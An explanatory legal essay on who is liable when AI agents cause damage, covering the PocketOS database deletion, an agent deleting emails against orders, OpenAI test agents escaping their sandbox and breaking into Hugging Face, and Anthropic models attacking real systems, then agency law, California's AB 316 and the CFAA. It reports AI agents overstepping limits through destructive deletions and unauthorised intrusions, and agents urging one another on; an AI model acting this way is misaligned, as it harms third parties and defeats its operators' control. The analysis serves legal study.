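# When an Overhelpful AI Agent Causes Damage: Who Is Liable, and Which Laws Apply Besides the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

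## What is an overhelpful AI agent, and what damage have such agents done?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions towards a goal. It runs commands, edits files, sends messages or buys things, often for hours without a person checking each step. An overhelpful agent pursues a goal its user set, but by means that neither the user nor the company behind the software approved. For instance, a programmer asks for a small repair, and the agent deletes a database while making it. Several agents did serious damage like this in 2026, and it is largely unsettled who has to pay for it. In the United States, people first turn to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking statute of 1986. Congress wrote it to address human intruders, and it is a poor fit for software that goes too far in carrying out a task. Older and more general law, such as contract,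 negligence and product liability, provides much of the answer.

The behaviour has no settled name. The cloud hosting company Railway (2026) uses the term "overeager agent". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the behaviour as "attempts to solve a user-provided task at hand by unwanted means", as opposed to the pursuit of some hidden goal (quoted in Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*). In an April 2026 risk report on the same model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that it sometimes took concerning actions to get round obstacles to a task, even though it was apparently the best-aligned model the company had released. A model that behaves well on the whole can therefore still do this. In most of the incidents below, too, something had blocked the assigned task before the agent took unwanted action.

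When an overhelpful agent causes damage, nobody wanted the harm and no human decision came between the software's action and the damage. Three similar cases raise different legal problems. If a user tells an agent to break into a rival's server, a human intended the harm and is the obvious defendant. If an attacker hijacks an agent, typically by planting instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read, the agent pursues the attacker's goal instead of the user's. If a chatbot only gives wrong information, such as a refund policy that does not exist, it does no harm until a person relies on it.

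These cases often involve four parties. The developer trains the model or builds the agent product, and these may be two companies. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work and gives it credentials, tools and limits. The user is the person or firm whose goal the agent is pursuing. A third party is someone the agent harms who has no contract with any of the others. In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal. An AI agent is not a legal agent in that sense.

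### PocketOS and the borrowed credential

On 24 April 2026 the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car rental firms with software for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes how the agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It then found an access token (a string of characters that works like a password for software) in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, a single command to delete a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the live data, and Crane found that the backups had been deleted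 too.

Nobody had asked for any deletion. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab likewise writes that the agent treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. Railway's system carried out the request because it had a valid token, just as it would have done for a company's own script. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account.

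An agent's instructions and its credentials can therefore allow very different things. PocketOS's instructions were for a small job in a test environment, but the token gave access to the whole business. A lawyer who asks whether the agent had "permission" has to say whether that means permission under the instructions or under the credentials, and several of the laws that might apply give different results depending on the choice.

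The two companies disagree about why the token was so powerful. According to Crane, Railway offered no way to limit a token to particular operations, so every token was in effect a master key. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but he concedes that the process for creating one did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access. They may partly be describing different limits, since a token restricted to one project could still delete that project's data. This dispute would be central in a lawsuit because it bears on whether PocketOS, Railway or both were careless.

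When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent produced a "confession" listing the rules it had broken, including a ban on destructive commands without an explicit request. A defendant's lawyer could point out that the rule as quoted concerns commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and does not mention cloud storage. The confession is also weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a model explaining its actions afterwards may only be producing a plausible account.

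The immediate harm fell on people outside the company that was using Cursor. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of their bookings. Three months of bookings were missing, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild them from payment histories and calendars. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later recovered the database, apparently in full. Railway now lets customers undo deletions made through this route within 48 hours. The remaining harm was mostly lost working time, and perhaps lost trade.

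PocketOS was both deployer and user here. The two developers were Anthropic, which had trained the model, and Cursor, which had built the product. The rental firms had contracts with PocketOS, so they have someone to sue but, unlike the drivers at the counter, were not third parties in the strict sense.

### The OpenClaw inbox

Two months earlier, a smaller incident had drawn a good deal of attention because it happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She had connected an autonomous agent called OpenClaw to her main email inbox. Her instruction was to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent deleted more than 200 emails. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. Headlines saying it had deleted her whole inbox overstated the loss.

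The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue blamed the size of her real inbox, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, so when a long session reaches that limit, the software compresses the earlier part to make room. The instruction to wait may have been lost in that compression. Yue had also removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's settings.

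Only the user lost anything, so there is little to litigate. The case is useful because Yue had clearly forbidden what the agent did, whereas PocketOS's rules left some room for argument about what they covered. Despite Yue's instruction, the agent still had the technical ability to do it.

### OpenAI's models inside Hugging Face

The largest incident came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the models' work. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent must find and exploit flaws in software. To measure the models' full capabilities, it had switched off safeguards that protect its public products, a choice with its own legal consequences. The models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet, and targeted Hugging Face because they inferred that it might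 hold the answers to the tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed".

Reports of how long this lasted vary, mostly because they measure different things. Hugging Face's technical timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions over some four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July. That includes an early stage in which the agents were working through other companies' systems. Hugging Face says the agents were inside its own infrastructure for roughly two and a half days, according to a passage reproduced in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*. OpenAI's technical report is consistent with this, dating the compromise to between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its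 own side until 19 July. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed connected to the tests. An intrusion is expensive to clean up even when little is taken. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, according to the page for SANS's security training course *SEC536*.

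To explain why the models went so far, OpenAI points to tasks that gave them no safe way to give up. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from that group. Many agents already had the answer they needed but carried on because they had read in public documents that the grader would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, and the break-in earned them no extra points.

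Lawyers will be interested that, according to OpenAI, the agents sometimes noted the problem in their written reasoning. One log reads: "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." Some agents refused to take part. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code, then went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO". This exchange makes it harder to distinguish an overhelpful agent from a hijacked one, although here the outside instruction came from another copy of OpenAI's own software.

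The other detail is that OpenAI had early warnings. An internal team had seen an agent gain forbidden internet access in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 27 June responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI repaired the affected system in early July, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The company now accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signals. A plaintiff who has to show that OpenAI could have foreseen the harm would start with these warnings.

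Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, first asked OpenAI to publish the agents' full activity records and commit $100 million worth of computing power to help the Hugging Face community build defences, rather than starting with a lawsuit. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, written in late July, reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither request. It also reports that security researchers dispute Delangue's description of the attack as autonomous and blame a badly configured test environment. OpenAI's later report describes a chain of previously unknown flaws, which makes simple misconfiguration seem an inadequate explanation, though the missed warnings were human failures.

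On 29 September 2026 a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in California, a day after Florida's attorney general asked a court to temporarily halt OpenAI's development work. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST relies on California's unfair competition and computer access laws and argues that the incident diverted its own work and resources. LASST wants an injunction, a court order against future conduct. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's models entered, is not the plaintiff, so the case will not settle what OpenAI owes it.

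### Anthropic's four incidents

The Hugging Face news led Anthropic to search its own records. After reviewing 141,006 test runs, it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026. A fourth incident, from January 2026, was found in August, and the company disclosed it in September in "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents". The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

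All four arose from exercises in which the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration in environments built by an outside partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
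- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An internal research model scanned some 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it had tried and failed to abandon its task.

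In July, Anthropic described these cases as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulated ones. In September it withdrew much of that assessment, writing that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still went ahead, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, was much less likely to proceed when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, meaning that the models read the evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue, and to recklessness, a tendency to press on with a task even when that could cause harm.

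These are clearer cases of overhelpfulness than they may seem, because the models had orders to attack something, and Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide. Victims may not know they have a claim. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion. The total could grow, since Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible cases of problematic agent behaviour. The four cases also exclude an episode that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that testers in that episode had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose.

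### Civil and criminal liability

In a civil case, one person or company (the plaintiff) sues another (the defendant), usually for damages (money to compensate for a loss) or an injunction. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, the standard of proof is higher, and the penalty may be a fine or prison. For most serious crimes, the prosecutor must also prove a mental element, which means that the defendant acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness. Recklessness generally means consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk. Some civil claims have a mental element too. LASST's complaint relies on a California statute that covers a person who "knowingly" gains access without permission, so it alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers had actual knowledge or were wilfully blind. Negligence has no such mental element and requires only a failure to take reasonable care. Legal experts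 in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect most civil suits against AI companies to depend on it. Strict liability doesn't require proof of carelessness.

An AI agent cannot be a defendant, because courts hear claims against legal persons, meaning human beings and bodies such as companies that the law treats as persons. It also owns nothing that could pay damages, and a prison sentence would be meaningless. Every claim therefore needs attribution, which means treating what the software did as the act of a particular person or company. Attribution is harder when the law requires a mental element such as recklessness. Anthropic calls a model reckless to describe a pattern in its behaviour, but a court that has to find recklessness will look for a human being who knew of the risk. Schneier asked in August why nobody was charging OpenAI under the CFAA, and compared the incident to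 the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that spread across the early internet and led to its author's conviction. But Robert Morris wrote and released the worm himself, whereas nobody at OpenAI, by the company's account, told a model to enter Hugging Face.

### The cloud-bill example

None of the real incidents raises every legal question at once, so an invented example is more useful here. A small firm stores its own records and a client's customer data with a cloud provider, and it tells an AI agent to cut its cloud bill. The instruction doesn't mention deleting data or signing contracts. The agent finds an administrator's credential in an old file, uses it to look through the firm's storage, and deletes whatever it judges to be unused.

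The agent judges badly, and its deletion destroys the firm's own records, a $40,000 loss, and the client's customer data, a $60,000 loss. The agent also signs the firm up to an $18,000 annual plan with the cloud provider because the plan comes with a discount, and the bill goes down.

The firm is both user and deployer. A separate company, the developer, trained the model, sells the agent, and has a contract with the firm. The client has a contract with the firm but not with the developer. The client's customers, whose data has disappeared, are third parties with no contract with either the firm or the developer. The cloud provider received valid commands and an order that appeared genuine, and will expect to be paid $18,000.

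## In law, whose act is it when the agent acts on its own?

In the cloud-bill example, the client that lost $60,000 of customer data will probably sue the firm, and the firm may argue that it deleted nothing because nobody there typed the command or wanted it to run. A court could still hold the firm responsible, either by treating the agent's deletion as the firm's own act or by faulting the firm's people for an earlier mistake, such as leaving an administrator's credential in an old file. Negligence law covers the earlier mistakes. Whether the deletion counts as the firm's act is a question of attribution, and American lawyers usually start with agency law, the rules on when one person's conduct has legal consequences for another.

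### Why a program is not a legal agent

The standard reference on agency law is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of judge-made law that does not bind courts but often guides them. It defines agency as a relationship in which an agent acts on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control, with the consent of both. Both must be legal persons, and a program is not one because it has no rights or duties of its own. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* classes a program with typewriters, calculators and fax machines, as an instrument of whoever uses it. Agency law treats a program's malfunction like that of any other equipment, even if its designer and user did not expect it.

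So the act is the user's. This settles much of the question of responsibility for orders and messages, since an order sent from the firm's fax machine is the firm's order. It settles much less about liability for damage. If a well-maintained car's brakes fail and it hits a wall, the wall's owner usually still has to prove that the driver was careless, even though nobody else was driving.

DeMott wrote around 2006 about programs that made transactions within limits their programmers had set. An overhelpful agent picks steps that nobody listed, so lawyers keep returning to the rules for human agents, even though those rules do not strictly apply.

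### Authority and ratification

A human agent has actual authority to do something if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that for an AI agent, a court could look for express authority in the user's commands and settings, and for implied authority in the user's habit of letting the agent do a certain kind of task without stepping in. Software does not have beliefs in the sense the rule requires, so a court would presumably have to ask what a reasonable person would understand from the same instructions.

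A reasonable employee told to cut the cloud bill might think they could move to a cheaper plan, but would be very unlikely to think they could wipe a client's records without asking. Summer Yue's case is even clearer, because she had told her agent to wait. Under the Restatement, actual authority also ends when circumstances should make the agent realise that the principal would no longer agree. A human who wrote that an attack was "potentially outside intended scope", as one of OpenAI's models did, would have trouble claiming they reasonably believed that anyone approved.

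Apparent authority protects third parties who reasonably believe that an agent has authority, provided the belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. DeMott illustrates it with two American cases. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a man who held no position at Recovery Express used an email address at its domain to order scrap railcars, and left more than $115,000 unpaid. The court refused to make the company pay, reasoning that otherwise any employee with a company address, "down to the night watchman", could commit it to the same contracts as its president. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison* (1917), Edison's agent hired singers on ordinary terms, although Edison had privately told him to promise payment only out of a recital's revenue. Edison had to pay because the singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual limit.

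An outsider can probably infer more about someone's authority from an administrator's credential than from an email address, because the credential is meant to show who may give orders on the account. The cloud provider, like the singers, could not have known about limits that existed only in the firm's instructions to its agent.

A principal can ratify an unauthorised act after it happens. A principal who knowingly accepts the act's benefit may lose the right to disown it, so if the firm learns of the $18,000 plan and keeps the discount, it will struggle to deny the order. Ratification is of little use to the client whose data was deleted, because the firm is unlikely to approve the deletion once it finds out.

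### Is an overhelpful agent on a detour or a frolic?

For harm to outsiders, the closer comparison is with employees. Under the rule of *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), an employer is liable for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) that its employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. Under the Restatement, an act is within that scope if the employee is performing assigned work or following a course of conduct that the employer controls. An act falls outside it if it was part of a separate course of action that the employee did not intend to serve the employer in any way.

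An employer can therefore be liable for an act it did not permit. A delivery driver who speeds against orders is still doing the employer's work. Lawyers have long distinguished between a detour, such as leaving the route to avoid traffic, and a frolic, such as taking the van to the beach for the day. The employer is liable for an accident during a detour, but usually not for one during a frolic.

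If purpose is the test, an overhelpful agent is almost by definition on a detour. PocketOS's agent deleted the storage volume as a step towards fixing a mismatched credential, and Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise in its four incidents. The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify because OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do, and a model that steals the answers ruins the measurement. Still, the models were trying to complete tests that OpenAI had set, and the exclusion applies only where the employee means to serve no purpose of the employer. A court might still decline to treat the attack as a detour, because judges also consider how far an employee strayed, and the models spent several days breaking into other companies' systems when their task was to take a test.

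Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, makes a different distinction. An agent shows "autonomous drift" when it changes its own subgoals or takes unvetted actions without stopping to confirm them with the user. Yao compares this to frolic and detour and to strict product liability, which would tend to move the claim from the user towards the developer. Read literally, the definition covers the PocketOS deletion. But Yao's central example of drift is a companion chatbot that slides into encouraging self-harm, and that chatbot had no assigned task.

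Yao puts agents that receive a goal and choose the means in a separate category, collaborative planning. Yao's example is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He told the organisers he could not pay for the sponsorship, and ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. For Yao, the crucial question is whether the sponsorship was part of a plan Heyneman shared or a route the agent chose without asking him.

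That is a sensible way to find out what a user approved. But if courts used it to decide who pays, a deployer that switched off confirmation steps could owe less, because more of its agent's actions would count as drift, unless the court counted that choice against it. DeMott avoids this problem by rejecting the comparison between a malfunctioning program and an employee on a frolic. In her view, the program's user therefore cannot escape liability by calling the malfunction a frolic.

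### Four competing accounts

**The agent as a tool.** In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary James Li treats it as settled that AI agents are tools and that their actions belong to their owners. But the owner of a tool is often liable only for carelessness. If the firm had given the agent clear instructions and a narrow credential, and the agent had got around both, the firm might not have been careless, in which case the client could not recover anything from it in negligence.

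*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) points out that the legal division between persons and objects works best when the objects are predictable and under someone's control. *Machines Without Principals* likewise accepts the tool view for present machines but doubts that it will suit fully autonomous ones. Defenders of the tool view can reply that the law has long dealt with unpredictable property. As Alexander and colleagues note, owners can be strictly liable for their animals, and product liability traces harm from manufactured goods back to a person. This is a good reply, but it means that under the tool view, someone harmed by a blameless firm's agent is compensated only where some form of strict liability also applies.

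**Objective standards.** Many laws depend on what the defendant intended, so a company might escape them by handing the work to software, which has no intentions. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose objective standards, which compare conduct with that of a reasonable person, regardless of what the defendant was thinking. They would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and would treat the people and companies that design, maintain and use it as its principals. They argue that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not lower anyone's duty of care. For example, if a human bookkeeper would have been negligent to delete a client's files, the firm would not avoid liability because software deleted them.

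Ayres and Balkin argue in part that courts require proof of a guilty mind to protect human freedom, and a program has no freedom to protect. But the defendant who pays the fine or goes to prison is a human being or a company run by human beings. Under their proposal, a statute that punishes knowing misconduct would start to punish careless deployment. Ayres and Balkin could reply that deploying a risky program is itself a human choice, and that their worked examples, defamation and copyright, are mainly about civil liability. That reply works for ordinary damages claims, since negligence law already disregards what the defendant was thinking, but it fails for crimes, where a court could hardly adopt the proposal without rewriting the statute. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) more cautiously propose a list of factors for deciding when to treat AI conduct as intentional under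 a particular legal doctrine.

**Holding deployers liable as employers are** (*respondeat superior*) would go further, because even a careful deployer would pay. Lior (2020) examined the analogy at article length in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, and the Institute for Law & AI, in *Insuring emerging risks* (2024), considers it plausible that courts could extend *respondeat superior* to AI agents. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that if a business were liable for its human staff's mistakes but not for its AI's, it would have a reason to replace the staff even if the AI did the job no better.

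Critics of the comparison between AI agents and employees focus on control. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that *respondeat superior* presupposes an employee whom the employer has the right to control, whereas an AI system's actions may be autonomous and unforeseeable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes control as weakening by degrees. A system that calls one fixed function is under control, but one that decides whether, when and in what order to act is harder to compare to an employee.

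The Restatement, however, requires only a right to control how the work is done, and employers have that right even over staff who use a lot of judgement. A deployer chooses an AI agent's instructions and credentials and can normally shut it down, which is more control than most managers have over their staff.

Under the employer model, it isn't obvious which company was the "employer", because PocketOS, Cursor and Anthropic each controlled something about the agent that deleted the database. Schneier would choose the deployer. An employer is also vicariously liable only for an employee's tort, and software cannot commit a tort because it owes no duty to anyone. A court would have to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been negligent, so in practice the employer model needs something like Ayres and Balkin's objective standard.

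**Partial legal status.** *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes "A-corps", companies with limited liability through which people would deploy AI agents. Humans cannot perfectly monitor their agents, and making them pay for harm they could not practicably have prevented deters nothing. One objection is that a deployer could put a powerful agent into a company with no money. The paper replies that courts can already hold a company's owners liable in some circumstances, and that legislators could make A-corps' owners fully liable if experience showed the need.

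Shruti Rajagopalan raises a more basic objection in an article excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). For two thousand years the law has given legal personality to non-human things, from corporations to Hindu idols and rivers, but always through human officeholders whom a court can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such person behind it. A proposal that kept an identifiable human in charge of each A-corp would meet part of this objection, though a court could then hold that human responsible instead. Gervais and Nay also think that attributing AI conduct to people and companies serves the practical purpose of legal personhood.

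Only a legislature could grant any such status. According to Alexander and colleagues, AI systems are legal objects in every jurisdiction that has addressed the question.

### What courts and tribunals have decided

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on incorrect information about bereavement fares from the airline's chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that harms someone who relies on it. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" and called that "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Sookman, 2024). It treated the chatbot as just part of the airline's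 website.

The decision clearly rejects the idea that software can take the blame, but it was an easy case. Air Canada gave no reasons for its position, and according to the law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024), nobody seems to have given evidence on how the chatbot worked or who had built it. The chatbot was also doing the job Air Canada had given it, answering customers' questions, and although it did that job badly, it took no action that anyone had forbidden.

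In July 2024, a federal court in California allowed discrimination claims to go ahead in *Mobley v. Workday* against Workday, which sells software that screens job applicants. The theory was that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers using its product. Some summaries, including Li's, describe the AI system as the agent, but the defendant is Workday, a company and so a legal person. The ruling therefore departs less from the Restatement than those summaries suggest. It matters because it lets a plaintiff sue the vendor as well as the deployer. In May 2025 the court certified the case as a nationwide collective action, but neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated. The alleged fault lies in how the software screened applicants, which was its assigned task, so this case doesn't involve overreach either.

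Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, had linked two publishing companies to scams and subscription traps. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop repeating most of the claims or face fines of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG München I, 2026). German courts normally treat a search engine as an indirect contributor to unlawful content, liable only after someone reports an obvious violation. This court held Google directly liable. It treated the overview as Google's own statement because the overview organised and evaluated the material in its own words and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The court also reasoned that Google had to accept the results as its own because it had introduced the AI, offered it to users, and alone had influence over its algorithms.

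This reasoning would apply to AI agents more easily than the reasoning in *Moffatt*, because it depends on who controls the system. But Google both built the AI and offered it to the public, so the court did not have to choose between a developer and a deployer. The case also concerned a false statement, and the AI had made it in answer to a query rather than by taking an action nobody requested. The court granted an injunction, which requires no fault under German law, and awarded no damages.

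Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026). Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on the same result, with related decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. That seems a little too confident, because four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court held that Google was not itself using a perfume maker's trademarks when its AI texts mentioned them. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) reconciles the two rulings by noting that the Berlin texts stayed close to the search results, whereas the Munich texts contained invented claims.

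*Amazon v. Perplexity* does involve an AI agent that acts, but it is a computer-access dispute about a shopping agent that did what its users asked. So none of these decisions shows how a court should treat an agent that pursued its user's goal by means the user would have refused.

### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, rules out one defence. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". That wording covers developers, deployers and users. Maggy Krell, the Assembly member behind the bill, seems to have had chatbots in mind, since the statement in Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) mentions AI that had coaxed children into self-harm. But the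 law's definition of AI covers systems whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments", which fits an agent that deletes files.

The statute creates no new ground for suing, so a plaintiff still has to prove a claim under existing law, such as California's general duty to take ordinary care, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee set out in its analysis of the bill. Defendants can still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and present evidence about the comparative fault of others, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. So if the cloud-bill client sued in California, the firm could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion or that the developer should bear part of the loss.

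AB 316 bars a developer from arguing that the agent acted autonomously, but not from arguing that no one could have predicted what it did. The two arguments may be hard to tell apart because they rely on much the same facts. A judge might also refuse to hear the argument that an agent had gone off on a frolic, since that is close to arguing that it acted autonomously. The defendant would answer that AB 316 removes only defences, while scope of employment is something the plaintiff must prove.

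Under AB 316, OpenAI could not defend itself in a California civil case merely by saying that no human directed the Hugging Face attack. But AB 316 does not help LASST prove the human knowledge that the state's computer access statute requires.

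## Does the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act reach an agent nobody told to break in?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), as it stands, probably does not reach an agent nobody told to break in. The CFAA is a criminal law that victims can also use to sue, and the offences that best fit a break-in by an AI agent all require someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer. The victim of an overhelpful agent can usually prove the break-in and the damage, but not that any person meant to access the computer. Some lawyers think proof of recklessness can be enough. The few relevant decisions leave that argument open only slightly, mainly where a company already knew that its agents were getting out.

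### What a prosecutor or plaintiff must prove

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is section 1030 of title 18 of the US Code. It protects computers used in interstate or foreign commerce, which in practice means almost anything with an internet connection. Four of its provisions could matter for an AI agent.

| Provision | Conduct | Result | Mental element for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2)(C) | Intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access | Obtaining information | None |
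| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sending a program, code or command | Damage without authorisation | Intent |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation | Damage | Recklessness |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation | Damage and loss | None |

"Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, programs or systems, so deleting a database counts. A person "exceeds authorized access" by entering with permission and then obtaining or altering information that is off limits. Provisions (a)(5)(B) and (C) do not cover such insiders, because they apply only to outsiders with no permission at all.

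Section 1030(g) lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue for compensation or an injunction. The plaintiff must also show one of a few aggravating factors, and companies normally rely on a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Loss includes the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring systems, so Hugging Face, which rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, would easily meet the threshold. Proving the violation is harder, because a civil plaintiff must prove the same mental element as a prosecutor, although to a lower standard of proof.

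### Gates up or down

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided what it means to exceed authorised access under the CFAA. A Georgia police sergeant had searched a licence plate database in return for money, which his department's policy forbade. The Court held that he had not violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database and the policy restricted only his reasons for using it. The Court called its test "gates-up-or-down", meaning that "one either can or cannot access a computer system", or an area within it. A reading that covered improper reasons for access would have turned ordinary breaches of workplace computer rules into federal crimes.

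The CFAA is therefore of little use to PocketOS. The agent's token gave it access to PocketOS's own hosting account, so the gate was up, and the instructions it ignored resemble the police department's policy. The same reasoning applies to the cloud-bill example because the administrator's credential belonged to the firm. In both cases the agent overreached badly, but only within systems its user could access.

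Suppose instead that the old file had contained the client's administrator password, and the agent had used it to enter an account the client ran for itself. This would be access without authorisation, because having someone else's password does not give a person the right to use it. Using a leaked token at Hugging Face would also be access without authorisation. In these cases, the dispute is about who accessed the computer and whether that person meant to.

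In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether a contract or written policy can count as a gate, or only a technical barrier can. It also did not decide what happens when a user gives someone access and the computer's owner objects.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, had dealt with that problem in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power, a rival social network, logged in to its users' Facebook accounts with their permission and sent messages promoting itself, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that Power needed permission from Facebook as well as from the users. It compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can throw that person out, whatever the friend agreed to. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), no court had applied this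 reasoning to AI agents until Amazon sued Perplexity.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent called the Assistant that can shop on Amazon from a user's account. Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that it did not allow this. Perplexity went ahead, and declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and its California equivalent. On 9 March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until trial. The judge followed *Power Ventures*, reasoning that the users' permission was not enough because Amazon had withdrawn its own. Appeals judges suspended the order about a week later, as SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported.

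On 4 August a Ninth Circuit panel vacated the injunction. It did so by asking who had accessed the website's computers, a question the judges in *Power Ventures* had passed over. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and that word means a person or a company. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes a passage that calls the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". That left Perplexity and the user as the parties who might have accessed the computers.

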